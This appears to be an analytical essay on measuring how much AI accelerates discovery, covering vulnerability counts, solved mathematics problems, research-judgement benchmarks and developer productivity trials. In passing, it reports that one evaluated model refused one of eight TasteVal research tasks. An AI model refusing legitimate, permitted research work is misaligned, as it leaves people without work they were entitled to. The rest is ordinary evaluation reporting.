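The success rate on a fixed list of problems measures what AI can do under set conditions, but not how much faster a field is making discoveries, which also depends on how many people use AI, what they spend and which problems they choose. In August METR tried to measure the overall pace in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which gathers dozens of public records of discoveries and looks for a change in slope around the start of 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR cautions that mistakes probably remain.

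The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8-fold |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | Nearly 3-fold |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5-fold |

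Non-trivial flaws increased too, although the increase was generally smaller for more severe ones. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed*, gives a later count of vulnerabilities that let a stranger break into business systems without a login or a click from anyone inside. He reports 617 in July to September 2026, compared with about 126 per quarter in 2025. He attributes most of the rise in vulnerability counts to defenders finding more bugs, and many of those bugs must have existed for years. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly.

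METR found some acceleration in mathematics, but the evidence was weak. Submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that count measures writing more than discovery. Solutions to Erdős problems also became more frequent, but METR had to infer their dates from the papers cited on Bloom's site. The rate had already gone up in 2024, for reasons METR couldn't explain.

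Older lists of problems give cleaner counts, but few of their problems have been solved recently. Ben Green, a number theorist, maintains a list of 100 open problems, and people solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025. In about the first eight months of 2026, people or AI solved two more and half of a third. Even if we count the half as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in eight months about one time in eight. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had no AI solutions.

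METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, where people try to make an algorithm faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its recent gains are no larger. The software company Gurobi reported that its programs for scheduling and similar problems became 13.1% faster in 2024 but only 0.6% faster in 2025. AI contributed a few records in nanoGPT and other competitions to train small models quickly, but the overall pace of improvement didn't clearly change.

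This is surprising if AI advances fastest where results are easy to check. Optimization results are at least as easy to check as vulnerabilities, since anyone can time a program or play two chess engines against each other. Easy checking may be necessary for rapid progress with today's methods, but it evidently isn't sufficient.

METR suggests four explanations. People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities. In April, for example, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, either because of the nature of the problems or because companies have trained it more on them. Companies may be keeping improvements to their own algorithms secret. Finally, poor data may hide an acceleration in fields where discoveries are hard to date.

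Secrecy seems a good explanation for algorithms used to train AI, since they are commercially valuable and companies say they have used AI to improve their own systems. It is a poor explanation for Stockfish, which is open-source and has no comparable commercial reason for secrecy. The type of measurement probably matters too. Every new vulnerability adds one to the count, however many people have already found, whereas an optimization record changes only when someone beats the best result. Doubling the effort might therefore nearly double a count for a while but barely affect a record.

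A theoretical advance may also do little to make programs faster in practice. OpenAI's October release included a method for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that needs very slightly fewer steps than the standard method on large enough inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon. It would count as a major discovery on a list of theorems, but it wouldn't noticeably change measurements of how fast programs run.

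### The hundred most-discussed problems

The evidence for mathematics was much stronger by December, when *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Two baselines give an idea of how unusual this is. At most 31 solutions in the 34 years to 2025 is fewer than one a year, so six months at that pace would bring half a solution at most. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years. For 100 open problems, the expected number of solutions in six months is then

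100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35.

Famous problems were solved at about 70 to 90 times these baseline rates. The exact multiple is unreliable, because both baselines are rough and remembered conjectures aren't a fair sample of all conjectures, but no plausible correction would remove an increase this large. METR's cautious conclusion in August was reasonable given the data it had, and most of the results that changed this assessment came later.

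One advantage of ranking problems by mentions is that nobody selects them for their suitability to AI. But this method favours problems that are old, have a recognizable name and belong to large fields. It may also favour solved problems if the count includes papers written after the solution, because a solution gives people a reason to discuss the problem. The ProofAtlas ranking is meant to measure importance more directly, but it relies on AI models' judgments of what matters in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the ProofAtlas top 500. Results on both rankings, despite their different methods, indicate that AI has moved well beyond neglected problems.

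The count is out of 100 problems, but it isn't a success rate like those on the fixed lists, because nobody knows how many attempts AI companies made at the 68 problems that are still open, or what they spent on them. Six months is also too short to distinguish a lasting change from a one-time gain on problems that happened to be within reach of the new models. If the same share of the remaining problems were solved in the next six months, that would be about 22 more. A much lower number would suggest that AI had already solved most of the problems it could, and that further progress would need better models or new theory.

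Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to find by searching and sometimes teach less than a proof. Counterexamples made up a similar share of the results in OpenAI's release (78 of 372) but a much larger share in the random sample (70 of 125). The likely explanation is that mathematicians have usually tried the obvious counterexamples to a famous conjecture and repaired any careless wording over decades of attention, but may not have done this for a recent one.

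### Who asked the questions

All these lists and counts measure proof work, because people had already formulated the problems. Gemini selected the OEIS conjectures, but it chose from statements in an encyclopedia compiled by people. None of the tests required a model to formulate a question that mathematicians would want to answer. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point about their own list, noting that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote Daniel Litt's remark that, in his work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

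A proof can involve building theory even when someone else posed the question, and Epoch AI wants its list of open problems to show whether AI does this. As of July, Epoch judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. In the random sample, 47 of the 55 proposed proofs introduced no definitions of their own, a crude indication of how rare theory building is. This is weak evidence about what the models could do on a harder problem, because a new idea doesn't always come with a new definition, and few conjectures in an ordinary paper need a new theory.

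Known techniques can still lead to surprising work. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. Recognizing that a tool fits an unfamiliar problem takes a lot of insight, and mathematicians build careers on it. But Sauer had already adapted the tool to geometry, and the count of solved problems doesn't include that contribution.

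Such a count would also omit certain definitions, even though they ended up in a 700-page book. Bessis values these definitions more than the classical problem that one of them helped him settle.

A better test of a solved problem's value is whether it leads to new questions. This test is also closer to Thurston's view that mathematics should advance human understanding. There is little evidence so far. For the result about zeros of the zeta function, Leech and colleagues list a later paper that builds on it and four others in the same release that cite it. The citations within the release show that AI can build on its own results, but they are little evidence of whether mathematicians find those results fruitful. The full Riemann hypothesis then superseded much of this result within seven weeks, before most mathematicians could have absorbed it.

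Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 solutions if they understood them. Some of that work has begun. While trying to understand GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. The rewritten version may prove as useful as the disproof, since another mathematician could apply it elsewhere, but it doesn't increase the number of solved problems.

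Evaluators could measure this follow-up work with the lists they already have. They could pair each problem that AI solved with a similar one that people solved, and after two years compare how many new conjectures, definitions and papers each solution had prompted. They would need to exclude papers by the original authors, and papers that AI wrote mainly because there was another result to extend. If the AI solutions led to much less new work, they may have contained fewer new ideas, or nobody may have explained them well. Evaluators could help distinguish these two explanations by having experts write clear accounts of a random half of the AI proofs.

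## Tests of judgement in machine-learning research

Evaluators can use machine-learning research to test some of the choices that the lists of open problems left to people. The research combines coding with decisions about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, so evaluators can keep the coding the same and vary who makes the decisions. Experiments often finish within hours, so evaluators can soon see how a choice turned out.

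### Separating the choices from the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work between two AI agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes an experiment in ordinary language but can't run it. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. One monitor rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another sends back reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. Differences in score should therefore come mostly from the Researcher's choices.

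The eight tasks are secret. They include selecting training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text to train a small model in nine languages, and the score is the model's average error, with every language counting equally. Equal shares would be about 55 million tokens each, but only 12 million tokens of Zulu are available, so the model would train on each Zulu page four or five times. The Researcher has to judge whether this repetition is worthwhile or use some of its computing time to find out.

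Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used for training AI, and runs one experiment at a time. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt at each became the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how efficiently a Researcher uses computing time:

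efficiency = expert's hours to reach score s / model's hours to reach score s

Here s is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes at s after 40 hours and the model passes s after 20, the model's efficiency is 40/20 = 2. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its efficiency is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean across runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. The oldest and newest models are far from the experts' level and hard to compare with them directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare those models with other models and convert the results to the human scale.

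| Model | Efficiency (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

An efficiency of 2.3 is like reaching in about 17 hours what the best expert reached in 40. Opus 5.5 also cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and a model's efficiency often differs enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

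Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The table gives them on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, so Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the experts. Both trends can be right because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. If an expert's last 20 hours improve the result by only a few per cent, a slightly better model can save many hours. Efficiency is the more useful measure for a company short of computing power, and forecasters need it for their models of AI progress. But 2.3 times the efficiency doesn't mean the research is 2.3 times as good.

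The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem and a score to improve, which are often missing in research. In a four-task variant, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts also worked with the scores available, and might have slowed down just as much without them.

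Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the AI models' solutions, and it found none with a newly invented component. The experts' solutions had none either. TasteVal therefore doesn't show that people are more inventive than AI, but it also can't show that AI has caught up with them at inventing methods. Forty hours of computing on an assigned task may be a poor setting for invention.

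### Shallow changes and new ideas

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a much longer record of human research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and each record builds on earlier ones. In April, METR (2026) sorted all 77 records since May 2024 by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Upgrading a software library counted as shallow, and adapting a known technique with some expertise counted as moderate. Deep ideas were new or came from an unexpected field. The clearest breakthrough was Muon, a training method invented for the contest that developers later used in large commercial models.

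Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. Most of the speedup therefore came from work that needed little originality. This may understate the value of the deeper ideas, because one of them, Muon, was useful well beyond the contest.

Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, and none introduced an invented idea. But about a third of all records since January 2025 were inventions, so even if AI invented at the same rate, four records would include no invention about 20% of the time:

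(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20.

METR also cautions that nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed or how much people had guided the agents. A shallow contribution can still require careful work. For example, one agent noticed that the program had not been applying one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment in August, in which 18 models completed 153 unattended runs. The company used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the record-holders' methods.

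| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to mean much. Fable 5's lead is much larger than this variation.

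Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or because their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. The rules may have encouraged some of this care, since they described the noise and required eight training runs to confirm a record. TasteVal had no such requirement, which may be why Fable 5.1 repeated so few experiments there.

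None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether the runs were limited by the models or by the contest. The comparison with the human record is also uneven, because the record built on many people's work over months, while each agent had days. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.7, with internet access, reached 2,930 steps and beat a human record of 2,990. Three months later, the human record was 2,600.

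If agents find mostly easy improvements, they should do best on small budgets. METR (2026) tested this in July on the original contest. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement in speed costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The best agents, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of at most about $3,000, and people did better on larger budgets. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They pick those apples cheaply, but hiring a second picker of the same height doesn't help much. Prime Intellect's finding that different models kept discovering the same ideas is consistent with this explanation.

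Newer models may outperform experts over a wider range of budgets. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted results against cost, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so the experts were not ahead at any budget tested.

### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

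The first question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality traits as directions in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. It should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The human authors helped set the budgets but didn't suggest promising approaches.

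Both papers failed: on a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. People had to repair one software fault, but the agents did all the other engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

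One of the five recurring failures in the logs was poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs. In the alarm project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that those signals don't work but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The experiments may have been sound, but they supported a much narrower claim.

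The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each could ask a separate AI agent to review its draft. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents being reviewed mostly added caveats and made smaller claims instead of redesigning their experiments.

The third failure was that the agents could not abandon a bad approach and start again. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about why the alarm couldn't work. The agents also managed their resources poorly, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

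Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether the first agent's problems came from its model or its scaffold. The new agent found a real dataset with the kind of change the alarm should detect, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. This spending pattern, the opposite of the first agent's, suggests that the problem was poor planning rather than just a habit of stopping early.

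The reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approaches. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which is an unfair objection because the agent had never seen that paper. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which they disclosed. Still, bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the reviewers gave specific reasons for such low scores and many of the same problems appeared in the AI reviews.

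The design also gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, even though reaching that conclusion might have shown better judgement than writing a weak paper.

### Why the results seem to clash

One explanation is that Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, is newer than both models in the shadow evaluations, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. But Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal and matched the best experts' final scores, which makes such poor papers surprising. Newer models still make serious mistakes of judgement. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a key finding.

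The length of the work probably explains less. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Opus 4.8 saved 110 steps in its first day and 272 in three days, so it could make progress over several days when it had a number to improve. TasteVal's results also don't depend much on the 40-hour limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated them for shorter limits, down to 10 hours, Opus 5.5's efficiency stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

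A more important difference is that TasteVal and the speedrun supply a measure of success. With a reliable score, as with Lean for proofs, agents can discard failures with little effort. TasteVal's Researcher also doesn't have to decide what would count as progress, and it doesn't have to judge whether its work is good enough to stop, because the rules require it to use the whole budget. Prime Intellect likewise prompted agents to keep going when they got stuck. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to make these decisions themselves, and they made them badly. Hiding the score in TasteVal only roughly halved efficiency, but those agents still knew that a score existed and what kind of solution to submit.

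The human comparisons also differ. TasteVal's experts had the same computing limit as the models and worked for a median of about 67 hours. The shadow evaluations compared six days of an agent's work with the standard of a top conference, which the human authors had spent months trying to reach. Nobody tested whether a good researcher could write an acceptable paper in six days on the same budget.

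Choosing an experiment may also require different skills from recognizing good research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the uncertainty in Fable 5's score is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers had strong opinions after discussion, so human agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, whereas TasteVal runs the experiments and measures the results.

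A different kind of test compares AI proposals with later human work. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The proposals came close on broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This may partly reflect poor judgement, but an excellent idea that nobody pursued would also score badly.

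A test in political science separates choosing a question from designing a study more cleanly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found in November that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The test covers one researcher's work in one field, but its results fit those from machine learning and suggest that newer models haven't removed the gap between the two skills.

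Some of the difference comes from the age of the models, but the best explanation is probably that current models choose and interpret experiments well when someone else has defined success, and are much less reliable at defining it themselves. If so, TasteVal is more informative about proof work, where the goal is fixed, than about theory building or philosophy.

### Experiments that could settle it

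The simplest test would repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models. If reviewers accepted papers written by Opus 5.5, the age of the earlier models would be the main explanation for the earlier rejections. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They will need new questions because the human authors' personality paper is now public. Using more questions would also make it easier to tell whether rejections were due to chance. Before the experiment, the coauthors' median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If every paper had that chance, reviewers would reject two out of two 49% of the time, but ten out of ten only 3% of the time.

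Evaluators could isolate the effect of a score by giving the same model the alarm question in two forms. One group of agents would receive only the question, as before, and the other would also receive real datasets and a program that scores each alarm. If only the second group built good alarms, the missing score would be the main obstacle. If both groups failed, the agents would probably lack the necessary ideas.

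Another experiment could test whether agents fail because they don't recognize dead ends. At fixed times, an expert would tell the agent either to continue or to start again, with no other advice. If the agents then produced good papers, that would mean they could already generate and test good ideas but needed help deciding which ideas to abandon. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluations suggest that models can often identify a bad draft. But every draft was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Evaluators should therefore include good papers that the models haven't seen.

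Human researchers should attempt the same questions with the same time and money, and reviewers should grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. The original authors are the best-informed reviewers but also the most likely to prefer their own approach, so each paper should have at least one other expert reviewer. If reviewers also rejected the human papers, six days would be too short for the task, and the AI papers' rejections would show little about AI in particular.

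None of these tests measures how well a model chooses a research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a set-up that could. GPT-6.1 Sol submits its five best candidate questions, receives one critique from another agent and decides which points to accept before it completes a paper. Evaluators could ask researchers in the field to propose five questions under the same conditions, remove the names, and have other experts choose which ones to fund. They could then give the chosen questions to the same team, so that differences in skill at carrying out the research didn't affect the comparison.

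## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds people up

A model that designs good experiments may still save a researcher little time, because the researcher has to instruct it, wait for it and check its work. Measuring uplift requires comparing work done with AI to work done without it. Since one person can't do the same task for the first time under both conditions, researchers usually assign people at random to one condition and compare the groups' averages.

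### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that METR ran in the first half of 2025, with AI tools that are now several generations old. METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

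The trial randomized tasks rather than people, so each of the 16 developers did some tasks with AI and some without. If it had split them into two groups of eight, one unusually fast programmer could have changed the result. Developers also had to define each task before it was randomly assigned, and the trial measured how long the task took. This mostly avoided a problem with counting lines of code or finished changes, where longer code, or one job split into three, can look like higher productivity.

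The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

| | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
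| Measured | 119 |

The slowdown is surprising because nobody had to use the AI. If developers had been able to tell when it would waste their time, they would have ignored it on those tasks, and access to it wouldn't have slowed them down much. Evidently they couldn't tell, although they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. A developer who finishes a task with AI sees only how long it took, and has to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

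Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, including much that nobody had written down, so the AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer.

The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the fact that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, by the developers' own forecasts. They also warned that the result might not apply to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or better models. The result is obsolete as a measurement of today's AI. The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured is more likely to remain relevant, because people still have to guess how long their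 work would have taken without AI.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results did not reliably measure the effect of AI, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

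Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't help with to a trial, the trial will show no saving.

Lower pay in the second trial made the problem worse. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which probably wasn't enough to persuade people to take part if they expected to lose a lot of time without AI. The pay cut also means that a difference between the two trials' results could come from a change in who took part as well as from better AI.

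Problems also arose after the coin toss, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it. One finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they finish will be easier than average, and working without AI will look faster than it is.

Timing tasks had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, recording an hour for each task counts one hour of work as three. Dividing the hour between the tasks would be more accurate, but few people track their attention that closely.

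The estimates moved in the expected direction. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, and a reanalysis supports this view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, so withholding those tasks would have lowered the average speed-up. Even the developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of only 25%, far below what some developers claim for themselves. Either those claims are exaggerated or the biggest gains were on work that never entered the trial.

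Randomizing people instead of tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make recruitment harder, because anyone who joined might have to work without AI for the whole study. Paying more for a shorter experiment should help. Another option is to give everyone the same task.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

In the pilot that METR published in November 2026, all participants used AI on the same task, making a model-training script run faster. They therefore couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to go back to working by hand. The eight-hour limit counted only active human time, which should make it easier to time people while they wait for agents.

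A slightly better final result can correspond to a large saving in time, as in TasteVal, the test of experimental judgement. The 1.8-fold speed-up of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't mean that the final scripts were 1.8 times as good.

The speedup over working without AI depends on how much the older model helped. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could track progress from one model to the next, but someone would have to do the task without AI at some point to provide a baseline.

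The pilot's main limitation is that it used only one task. A confidence interval based on the participants can account for chance in who received which model, but not for the choice of task. In TasteVal, a model's efficiency often differed enormously between tasks, and the same may be true here. The pilot's task was also unusually well suited to current models, because making a script faster involves a number to improve and quick feedback. The pilot is better evidence that such experiments are still possible than that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as productive.

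### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive happened to make it possible to study the same model in ordinary work. It cut off all access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, and customers didn't get access back until July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in their work on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of their work during the ban that mentioned a model mentioned Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark.

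Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes (pull requests) that became part of a project within seven days. Since merge rates can change for unrelated reasons, Hua used a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (users' rate with Fable 5 − users' rate without it) − (change in the comparison group's rate over the same dates)

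Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5 users was 94% with the model and 91% without it, while the comparison group's rate fell from 92% to 90% over the same dates. The estimated effect would be 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

The actual estimate was 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the period of the ban, when nobody had the model either, and found a difference of −2.6 points. That wasn't statistically significant either, but it suggests that differences of this size can appear without any change of model.

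Five ordinary model upgrades gave similar results. Among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more changes merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). These comparisons are more precise, but the developers chose when to switch.

The title of Hua's paper claims more than the evidence supports. More than 90% of the Fable 5 users' changes were already merging before the model came out, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 changes from the study, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, but is weak evidence of quality. The merge rate also doesn't measure speed, so Fable 5 could have halved the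 time each change took without affecting it.

The weekly counts are harder to dismiss. If the upgrades had made people much faster and they had used the saved time to make more changes of the same kind, the number of merged changes should have risen by more than 10%. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model can already do. The changes didn't become noticeably larger or more ambitious after the upgrades, which fits that explanation. But Hua looked at only one week on either side of each release, and people may need longer to learn what they can give a new model to do.

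This is probably also why the pilot and the withdrawal study seem to disagree. Research includes open-ended tasks, such as making a script faster, where a better model always has room to help. It also includes tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a bug. If the old model could fix the bug, a new one can at most save some time.

### What people report

Surveys can cover people and kinds of work that are hard to include in experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how AI had changed the speed of their work and its value to them, their team or their leadership.

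One of the three value questions asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times a year earlier and expected 2.5 times a year later.

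The sample wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to. Respondents also weren't always consistent. METR asked them what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI, a question designed to match the one about months, but the answers to the two differed noticeably.

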